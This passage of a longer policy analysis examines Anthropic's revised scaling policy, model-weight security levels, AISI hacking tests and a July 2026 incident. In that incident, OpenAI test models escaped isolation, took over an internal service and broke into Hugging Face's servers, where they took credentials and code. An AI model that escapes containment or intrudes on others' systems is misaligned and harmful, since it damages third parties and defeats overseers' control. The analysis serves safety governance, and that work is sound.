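In 2026, Anthropic removed an implied promise to stop developing and releasing models if it could not keep their risks acceptably low. Its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is a rare example of one AI developer using both approaches. For nearly two and a half years, Anthropic matched preset safeguards to preset thresholds. It then replaced most of that scheme with written arguments about risk.

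### Safety levels, 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. Anthropic called each required set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL), with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2. Anthropic (2026) explains that it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left higher levels mostly blank, hoping to fill them in once it better understood more capable models. Each level was in effect a baseline that Anthropic set itself for one tier of models.

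In October 2024, Anthropic published specific but non-binding plans for ASL-3. Anthropic (2026) lists four layers of protection against misuse: access controls, filters that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring of past conversations, and a procedure for fixing newly discovered jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards). To protect the model weights, Anthropic planned to require several people to authorise access, allow only approved software on staff computers, cut off unpatched devices, and plant fake weights to expose intruders. Apart from the fake weights, most of these measures would be familiar to a payment card assessor. The plans also included a compensating control, which was extra vetting for partners whose work needed looser filters.

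Precise rules made lapses easy to spot. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and those in one domain were not designed to establish the six-fold buffer the policy mentioned. These failings were small, but similar ones would be hard to spot if the policy required a "strong argument" instead.

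Anthropic responded partly by loosening the rules. Version 2.0, in October 2024, lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, dropped the fixed buffer and described ASL-3 by the result it should achieve. It also replaced prespecified tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, so the move towards argued cases began sixteen months before version 3.

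Anthropic switched on ASL-3 protections in May 2025. It says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, the AI filters that block requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons, and that the burden was reasonable. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite, agrees that the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the old policy, because the work needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities. Karnofsky is an insider, but his praise is more believable because he wanted to replace the scheme.

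The benefit to security was less clear. Karnofsky worries that ASL-3 drew effort away from routine improvements that would help against many threats and towards protecting weights, especially by limiting how much data can leave the network. US health organisations had the same problem when encryption rules diverted money from network defence. Staff also disagreed about whether ASL-3 was meant to stop a skilled employee with authorised access.

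Version 2.2, dated 14 May 2025, settled that question by excluding all sophisticated insiders from the standard. Earlier, the policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Anthropic argued that mass misuse was more likely to come from a jailbreak than from stolen weights. That argument is plausible, and NIST's baselines leave out insider threats too. But Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month it first had to meet it, which a company can do only if it writes its own baseline.

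### What version 3 asks for

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic promises to do, regardless of what its rivals do, from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Version 3.4 (2026) has four thresholds.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI can significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
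| AI can replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Apply ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise policymakers on early detection | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security against states |
| AI with access to sensitive systems could sabotage them | Report on its models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring | A strong argument that AI will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
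| AI can automate or dramatically speed up research | Complete listed security, logging and testing projects, and publish externally reviewed reports | A strong argument covering state-backed attackers, malicious staff and the AI itself |

The first row keeps a minimum standard. Anthropic may change individual measures, but their overall strength must not fall, and its classifiers must be at least as robust as the first ones it used. This resembles a baseline with compensating controls, except that Anthropic itself judges whether a replacement is as strong as the original.

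The recommendations in the last column don't list required controls. Anthropic says it found such lists "overly rigid" for future models and would rather specify what a developer must argue and which attackers the argument must cover. It acknowledges a drawback, which is that "one actor's view of what constitutes good risk assessment and mitigation" may differ greatly from another's. It would prefer to solve this by having third parties decide which developers must make these arguments and which arguments are good enough. That would be close to TSA's role for pipelines, but Anthropic makes the decisions itself until such a body exists.

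The policy relies mainly on two new kinds of document. One is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and which covers all its public models and certain internal ones. In it, Anthropic must describe the threat models, the evidence and the safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the analysis is adequate. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

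Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is an example of an argued case. Its contents list divides the argument about misaligned models (those pursuing goals their developers did not intend) into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that "threat modeling is sufficient". A reviewer has to judge each claim and whether the eight together support the conclusion.

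The other new document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals against which Anthropic grades itself. The goals are explicitly not hard commitments. By 2 April, five weeks after version 3.0, Anthropic had met two of them by launching its "moonshot" research projects on security and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Launching a project is an easy goal to meet, and Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

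### Three reasons for the change

Anthropic's first premise is that nobody can specify the right safeguards far in advance. The history of the policy partly supports this, since Anthropic never clearly defined ASL-4. But it described ASL-3 in 2023 and put it into practice twenty months later, with some revisions. Karnofsky accepts that lists work where developers understand the problem reasonably well, and thinks this is at least moderately true of ASL-3. The premise therefore supports keeping lists for familiar dangers and using arguments for unfamiliar ones, which is roughly what version 3 does.

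The second premise is that burdensome consequences discourage a company from admitting that it has crossed a threshold. Anthropic found the thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure inside the company to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, but he maintains that the company never made an unreasonable call.

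Some invented figures illustrate the pressure. Suppose a developer thinks its model has crossed a threshold with probability *p*, and that declaring this would force a pause costing it $5 billion. If the model has crossed and the developer denies it, the developer can expect to lose $10 billion in lawsuits and lost trust, and everyone else $100 billion. The developer gains from declaring only if 10*p* is more than 5, or *p* is above 50%. The public would want the pause if 100*p* is more than 5, or *p* is above 5%. If *p* is between 5% and 50%, the developer does better by denying the crossing, even though the public would want the pause.

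Now suppose a declaration requires only extra reports and reviews costing $100 million. The developer will declare once *p* is above 1%, and the public will learn about the danger much sooner, but the $100 billion is still at risk because no pause follows. A government could order a pause whenever a developer declares, but that would restore the $5 billion cost and with it the developer's reason to deny having crossed the threshold. Version 3 can therefore make a developer more honest without making the model safer. To get both, someone other than the developer would have to decide whether it has crossed the threshold, as NERC did when it applied fixed criteria to utilities that had left substations off their own lists.

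Anthropic's third premise is that restraint by one company doesn't fix a shared risk. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped and careless ones continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It also noted that one company may be unable to implement some of the strongest protections alone, citing the research organisation RAND, which describes the highest of its security levels for model weights as currently unachievable.

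This premise is a better argument against pausing unilaterally than against other safeguards. A filter on weapons questions prevents some harm even if a rival has none, and Anthropic kept its commitment to such a filter unconditional. The premise also doesn't support choosing bespoke analysis over a baseline, since a common minimum would bind rivals too.

### What depends on competitors

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces the history of the old policy's escape clause. The policy's first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second let it lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections.

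Version 3 instead starts with weaker commitments, which Anthropic promises to strengthen in three situations. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the automated research threshold.

- *Anthropic is ahead.* If it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
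- *Every competitor is careful.* If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their overall protection, and delay if necessary.
- *One competitor has a better safeguard.* If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The reversal matters most when Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals are doing. Such doubt left the stronger safeguards in place under the old policy, but leaves the weaker ones in place under the new one. One careless or secretive rival is also enough to release Anthropic from the second promise. If each of four relevant competitors independently has an 80% chance of being able to demonstrate strong safeguards, the chance that all four can is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The most likely situation is probably a close race in which at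 least one company's safeguards are weak or unknown, and none of the three promises requires a delay in that case. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause anyway. Karnofsky sees this part of the policy mainly as a statement of intentions, with little upside or downside.

### Objections and replies

Williams and Freund viewed version 3 rather negatively at first but became more positive. They worried most that dropping the implied pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a company would face a scandal if it broke a promise to pause, but that publishing a report admitting high risk and carrying on would not provoke the same reaction. They were less troubled than some other critics because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

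They also fear that rivals will copy the weaker promises without the new reports, which is reasonable because many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Another objection is that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and chooses what to redact. Williams and Freund suggest modest additions, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or board approval before the release of models above a certain level of ability. Since these would not depend on rivals, Anthropic's argument about collective action does not explain why it left them out.

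In its favour, they compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise, paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise until doing so harmed the company and then used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk its models added. Or it could drop the promise openly and explain why. They prefer the third option, and they welcome the Risk Reports' coverage of internal models, which can be dangerous before release.

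Critics on online forums were harsher. One recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Others argued that the conditional pause was the whole point of such policies, that people had made career decisions based on it, and that a commitment doesn't count as a promise if the company can rewrite it at any time. Some pointed to the money that Anthropic's leaders stood to make. Another complaint was that Anthropic treats weak political support for regulation as fixed, although its own statements help to shape that support.

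Karnofsky replies that the policies were meant to push companies to build safeguards and give regulators tested practices to copy, not mainly to produce voluntary pauses, and that early proposals included escape clauses. Karnofsky also rejects the claim that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, because the revision took about a year of effort. Karnofsky agrees that companies can't be left to manage these risks alone, but expects a unilateral pause today to look alarmist and encourage rivals.

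The reply about purpose is fair as far as Karnofsky's own writing goes, but it is a weaker answer to people who relied on what Anthropic let them believe. Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for the impression of a firm commitment, and Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct that impression. For a regulator, the episode is strong evidence that a voluntary baseline lasts only until the company decides it is too burdensome.

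### Thresholds that kept moving

Anthropic replaced preset safeguards with arguments, but it still needs thresholds to decide when it must make one, and these have been hard to apply. On 10 February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automating AI research, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out now took judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy abolished that threshold and kept only the higher one. This released Anthropic from a threshold that it was finding hard to rule out, though the public kept some of the analysis because Anthropic had already agreed to write reports on sabotage risk without waiting for a model to cross the threshold.

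It also stopped listing radiological and nuclear risks and dropped its references to cyber operations, which had been under assessment but were never a formal category. A developer that analyses its own risks also decides which ones to analyse, and Williams and Freund found no explanation in the policy for these changes.

Anthropic changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May. The February text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covered models that gave expert-backed teams significant help towards damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Version 3.3 lowered the required harm to damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse, but raised the required ability. To meet the threshold, a model must now stand in for one of the few hundred or so specialists a team would otherwise have to recruit. The first change makes the threshold stricter and the second makes it looser, so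 it is hard to say whether it is stricter overall.

The research threshold has changed most. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean either doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1 and called this a clarification that did not significantly change the policy's substance.

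The two meanings differ greatly. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and better algorithms add another three-fold gain, for a combined factor of nine. Two such years in one would be a factor of 81. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to supply a factor of 27, which is three years' worth of gains. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally, so research labour must speed up by the square of the gain in algorithmic progress. Tripling that progress would then take a nine-fold speed-up in labour, compared with two-fold on the reading Anthropic rejected.

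Version 3.4, effective 8 July, changed the definition again. A company-wide doubling of progress now counts if Anthropic observes or expects it, AI is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Anthropic would not count a steady or slowing pace, even if progress would be far slower without AI. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Cotra still described version 3.4 as the latest on 6 November.

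### The Risk Reports under outside review

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's analyses. METR (2026) first examined a February report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, then received a revised version on 3 March and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match. METR (2026) was more critical of the February Risk Report's section on automated research, finding in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, broad questions and framing. It also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully.

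Anthropic published its second report in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, notes that Anthropic's rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low". The post also points out that a gap in the weapons classifiers lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it. If the gap began after ASL-3 launched, it covered most of the protections' first fifteen months. A written promise to keep the filters at full strength would not have revealed the gap, so the floor in version 3 needs regular outside testing as much as the payment card rules do.

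On automated research, the public report stated that AI was making Anthropic's work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

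The report therefore understated the acceleration, though by a small margin and without reaching a dangerous conclusion. The direction of the error still matters, because "not yet by a factor of 2" put Anthropic below a threshold defined by doubling, which was the convenient result for the company. The omission also counts somewhat against the hope that reports would be franker if less depended on their findings, since the public version left out the doubt expressed in the private one even though the answer could no longer trigger a pause.

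On the same day, 5 November, METR published a broader study, which Lorica (2026) summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Over eleven weeks, a small team examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. An honest analyst could use these numbers to place Anthropic on either side of the threshold, so it matters a great deal who decides.

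Outsiders can't easily check METR's judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate reason and arguably a safety reason, but it is also an ordinary commercial reason, and readers can't tell how much each contributed. METR was at least able to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

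The terms of review have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report's section on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but a regulator would hardly accept an audit that the audited company could suppress. Anthropic still controlled access for the later study, but it gave METR far more data, including training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

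### The declaration of November 2026

In early November, Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the research threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thought the company had already crossed it. Anthropic said in an amended filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

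This fits Karnofsky's prediction that a company will find it easier to admit crossing a threshold when the admission does not force it to stop. But outside scrutiny and legal liability may have contributed as much as the redesign. METR's findings had appeared five days earlier, and a company can be liable for misleading investors in a listing document, whereas the Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary.

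Under the old policy, a dramatic acceleration of AI research would have required Anthropic to have much stronger safeguards ready or to pause, subject to the escape clause. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has to pursue the security, logging and testing projects in its own plan, many of which are already under way. It must also get a full external review of any Risk Report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewer would see a nearly unredacted report and could publish criticism without Anthropic's consent, as long as it left out confidential details.

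It is unclear whether the declaration triggers that review. The policy requires it when Anthropic concludes that a *model* has crossed the threshold, but the November statement was about the company's pace and its expectations of future models. Anthropic could say, without contradiction, that it has met the threshold and that no current model is highly capable. It could also commission the review anyway, as it has done with narrower reviews, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust could request one, as it has had the power to do since April.

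## Protecting model weights: security levels and control overlays

Anthropic cited RAND's security levels when it argued that one company may be unable to implement the strongest protections alone. RAND wrote those levels for protecting model weights, the part of AI safety closest to ordinary cybersecurity. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why a theft would matter so much. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. To run a stolen model, a thief with the finished weights needs only its architecture, which the weights may reveal, and computing power, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief can also use the model without restrictions or monitoring.

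Weights are easier to guard than a developer's other secrets because they are large. An engineer can remember a model's architecture, but a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. Copying two terabytes at a gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at a hundredth of that speed, it takes more than 18 days, which gives the developer more time to notice the theft.

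### Five attackers and five lists

RAND's researchers sorted attacks into five classes by the attackers' resources and abilities, then listed the ways an attacker could steal weights. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-authored the RAND report, counts 38 ways in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Experts estimated how feasible each way was for each class of attacker. RAND defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop, and gave each level a benchmark, a preliminary list of controls that should roughly achieve it.

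The rules for accessing the weights show how such a list grows. RAND's Level 3 benchmark covers interfaces that let staff use a model without letting them copy it, since most work does not require unrestricted access to the full weights. The entries for the other levels are invented but follow the same logic.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Example of a rule added at this level |
|---|---|---|
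| 1 | Amateurs | Staff need a password and a second factor |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights stay on company servers, never on laptops |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use the model through an interface that resists copying |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their standard operations | Two people must approve any change to that interface, which runs on an isolated network |
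| 5 | The most capable of those agencies, when the theft is a top priority | The company vets everyone who enters the building and inspects hardware before installing it |

A second authentication factor does little against an employee who already has a valid login, so Level 3 also requires the interface. Not all developers follow even the Level 2 example. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that researchers sometimes still keep weights on laptops, though the speaker expects developers to confine them to data centres.

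RAND's security levels combine a threat model with a baseline. A developer or regulator decides which attacker to stop, and that decision determines the list of controls. NIST instead sets its baselines by how much harm a breach would do, and Cyber Essentials addresses only one kind of attacker. RAND's levels also remain useful as attackers improve, because a developer that has every control on the Level 3 list but could not stop a criminal syndicate has not reached Level 3.

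The lists rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. The interviewees sometimes disagreed significantly, and most commented on only a minority of the routes. In later rounds, RAND showed them tentative scores before they answered, which may have made their answers more similar. But RAND had little other evidence, because it counted one known leak of a leading model, or arguably two. That is too few to compare theft rates with and without a control, as insurers have done for ordinary breaches.

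Securing the weights also leaves other secrets exposed. A later RAND report extends the five levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. These are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, so they are much harder to contain than weights. Some would fit in one email, so a cap on outgoing traffic would do almost nothing to protect them.

### Overlays for AI systems

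An overlay is a set of tailoring decisions made once for a whole class of systems. Without one, each organisation using NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue has to work out for itself which controls suit an AI system and how to apply them.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five overlays that NIST is writing for AI. Four are for organisations that use AI, with one each for generative models, predictive models, single agents and groups of agents. The fifth is for AI developers. The project took its present name in October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

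The developer overlay matters most for frontier weights. NIST (2025) proposed building it by matching the catalogue's controls to existing guidance on secure development and draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models. That concept paper came out in August 2025. Fourteen months later, the newest document on the project page was a January discussion draft outlining a different overlay, for predictive models (NIST, 2026), so developers still have no official list of controls.

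A group outside government has moved faster on Level 5, the hardest level. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out a first version of a standard, which they say should be updateable and designed to preserve productivity. The standard is an SP 800-53 overlay with 43 controls, and it aims for security against states by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staffing because developers must plan those years ahead and cannot easily move a data centre once it is built, whereas they can add a login rule in weeks.

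### What other industries' rules suggest

RAND returned to the subject in 2025 to study how government or industry could get developers to adopt such controls. Mitch and colleagues examined US security regimes for chemical plants, nuclear reactors, defence contractors and other organisations, and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Few of the interviewees worked at AI developers at the time.

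One security manager found the detailed rules for classified information easier to follow because they left no ambiguity. Other interviewees considered prescriptive rules too rigid, and one warned that organisations treat them as boxes to tick. For example, a rule that every site storing dangerous chemicals must have a fence makes little sense for one laboratory on an open university campus, where controlling access to the building would work better. Flexible rules avoid this rigidity, but they let a firm spend too little unless a regulator reviews its plan. Reviewers can also disagree about what is enough.

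Several regimes mixed the two. The chemical rules, which lost their legal authority in 2023, applied only to sites holding set quantities of dangerous substances. Each site could choose how to meet 18 security objectives, subject to review. TSA now takes a similar approach to pipelines. Outcome-based rules can become outdated too. The chemical regulator had not updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade, and some sites no longer found it relevant.

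For AI, Mitch and colleagues sketch three possible regimes.

| Regime | Who would have to comply | Type of rules | Expected security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Every developer of high-risk models | Prescriptive, outcome-based and risk-informed, with protection against states | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want government business | Prescriptive and risk-informed, in three tiers | Medium | Medium |
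| Industry certification | Developers that volunteer | Probably prescriptive, with some choice of method | Medium to low | Low |

They also describe a fourth option, self-regulation with government help, and expect it to give the least security. These ratings are predictions based on each regime's legal powers and coverage. They write that there is too little public data on the security of regulated organisations to show which approach gives the best security. The study is therefore better evidence about what makes firms comply than about whether compliance prevents theft.

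### The case for a mandatory minimum

Thieves would use much the same routes against any frontier developer, because every developer has staff accounts, servers, suppliers and employees with access. RAND could therefore draw up one list of 38 routes for the whole industry. In the break-even example, a baseline does best when most of the risk is common to developers in this way. The harm from a theft also falls largely on outsiders, so a developer has too little reason to pay for enough protection.

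A thief who wants a capable model can also target the least protected developer. Suppose five developers have equally capable models. Four each have a 2% annual chance of having their weights stolen, and the fifth has a 20% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen in a given year is about 26%. Halving the risk at each of the first four lowers that chance only to 23%, while a minimum standard that brings the fifth down to 2% lowers it to under 10%.

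Developers have not settled on a common standard by themselves. Mitch and colleagues note that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft draw on different standards, including NIST's catalogue, RAND's levels and commercial audit schemes. RAND accepts that companies are right to develop their own threat models, partly because they cannot safely share everything they know. But it warns that the "idiosyncratic view of one security team" could affect people far beyond the company.

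### What a minimum cannot yet require

Regulators cannot sensibly require Level 5 today because nobody knows how to reach it while keeping a frontier company running. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* acknowledges that this level of security is in tension with productivity and national competitiveness. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it, which suggests that developers cannot simply buy the controls. A law requiring Level 5 now would either stop frontier development or lead to many exemptions.

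Bespoke analysis is also more useful near the top of the scale. A state agency that has prioritized one company will study its suppliers, buildings and staff, and look for whatever the published list omits, so the company has to study the same things. At Levels 1 to 3, attackers are more likely to move on to an easier target.

These objections are good reasons to limit how strict a mandatory minimum is, but not to go without one. A developer preparing for state attackers still needs to use two-factor authentication and to keep weights off laptops. A minimum should also exempt models whose weights the developer has published, since anyone can already download them.

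### A hardened network that fell in every completed run

A more serious challenge to baselines came in December 2026 from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network without human help. In April, AISI had reported the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network, which it did in only three of ten attempts. The new network, Zero Energy, had stronger controls and no planted way in.

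*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the test with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI's chief executive had expected the test to hold for much longer.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | None | – | – |
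| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The conditions limit what the result can show. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks.
- The network had automated protection on its devices, but no people or AI systems were responding to alerts.
- One set of Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
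- The machines lacked security patches from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment.
- A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

Some of these conditions could also make the result an underestimate. AISI says that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide might improve the models' performance, and real companies often have old equipment that is easier to attack.

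The absence of safeguards in the test matters less for assessing weight theft than for assessing public use, because a thief could try to remove the safeguards and would face no monitoring by the developer. The test therefore gives some idea of what a thief would gain. AISI says the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet its "Critical" threshold. OpenAI says a model can meet that threshold by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

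The outdated patches matter more. When AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, the machines were at least ten weeks behind on updates. They would probably have failed a strict patching rule, so the test does not show that a complete and current baseline fails. The test also provides little evidence about detection. The median run took more than 15 hours, so a security team that noticed the intruder after three hours could have cut it off. A baseline for AI developers should require logging and monitoring, which Cyber Essentials does not.

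### Whether lists drawn from past breaches still work

Baselines, including the Cyber Essentials controls, are largely based on past attacks. RAND likewise included most of its 38 attack routes because attackers had already used them or something similar. If AI models now invent new routes, such lists could become outdated much faster.

So far, real attackers seem to be using AI mainly to exploit old weaknesses more quickly. The NCSC saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September, but none of the weaknesses involved was new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Earlier in November, its chief executive blamed flaws that organisations had "tolerated for far too long" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both statements came before AISI published its result, and the attackers they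 describe may not have had models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra.

That could change soon. In mid-2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027, and anyone could download it and run it without the developer's safeguards. A downloadable model that does original security research would count as a publicly available tool, so attacks that once needed experts would fall within the Cyber Essentials threat model.

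Defenders can use AI too, but *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) quotes an NCSC official warning that defenders cannot yet use it as freely as attackers. A company that lets an AI agent change its live network risks breaking it, which criminals don't have to worry about.

The NCSC's advice after the test suggests that the controls are still right but the old deadlines are too long. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC told organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. These measures are close to hardening and patching, which ranked highest in the insurance data, but the patching deadline is much shorter than CISA's three days. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) also says that AI progress changes the risk calculation for every organisation,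 so the agency behind Britain's best-known baseline was also asking organisations to redo their own risk analysis.

RAND's security levels offer a way to keep a minimum standard up to date, because they define security by the attackers a developer can stop. A regulator could require the familiar controls and, twice a year, have independent testers run the strongest available model against a copy of each developer's network, with the developer's security team on duty. If the model reached the weights, the developer would have to fix the weakness even if it had all the required controls in place. Each run of the model would cost $168, less than any other part of the test.

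## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got past the isolation meant to keep them off the internet and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The incident started a worldwide debate about AI safety, and a White House accord with leading developers followed in September. OpenAI had a published safety framework, security staff and monitoring tools at the time, so the incident helps show what baseline safeguards would add at a developer that already analyses its own risks.

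### Alerts, intrusion and discovery

The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI states that the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials, saw a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. The models also used four accounts on other services (OpenAI, 2026).

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The company used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to a model with published weights. A uniform rule that models must refuse hacking requests would cause the same problem unless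 it exempted vetted defenders. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access as a vetted defender.

OpenAI's report shows that its staff had several earlier chances to intervene.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees models reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to the hacking tests but advise that the tests need not stop |
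| 5 July | A second alert leads responders to an internal service that models have taken over. They shut it down |
| 7 July | The tests resume after some fixes |
| 8 July | Models reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Models break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe |
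| 19–20 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and discover its own role |

OpenAI therefore learned of its role about a week after the intrusion ended. Security Affairs reports that sources who spoke to Reuters gave a similar order of events. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published a separate 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). All three alerts fall outside those dates, so the public account of how staff handled them comes mainly from OpenAI.

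### What the Preparedness Framework required

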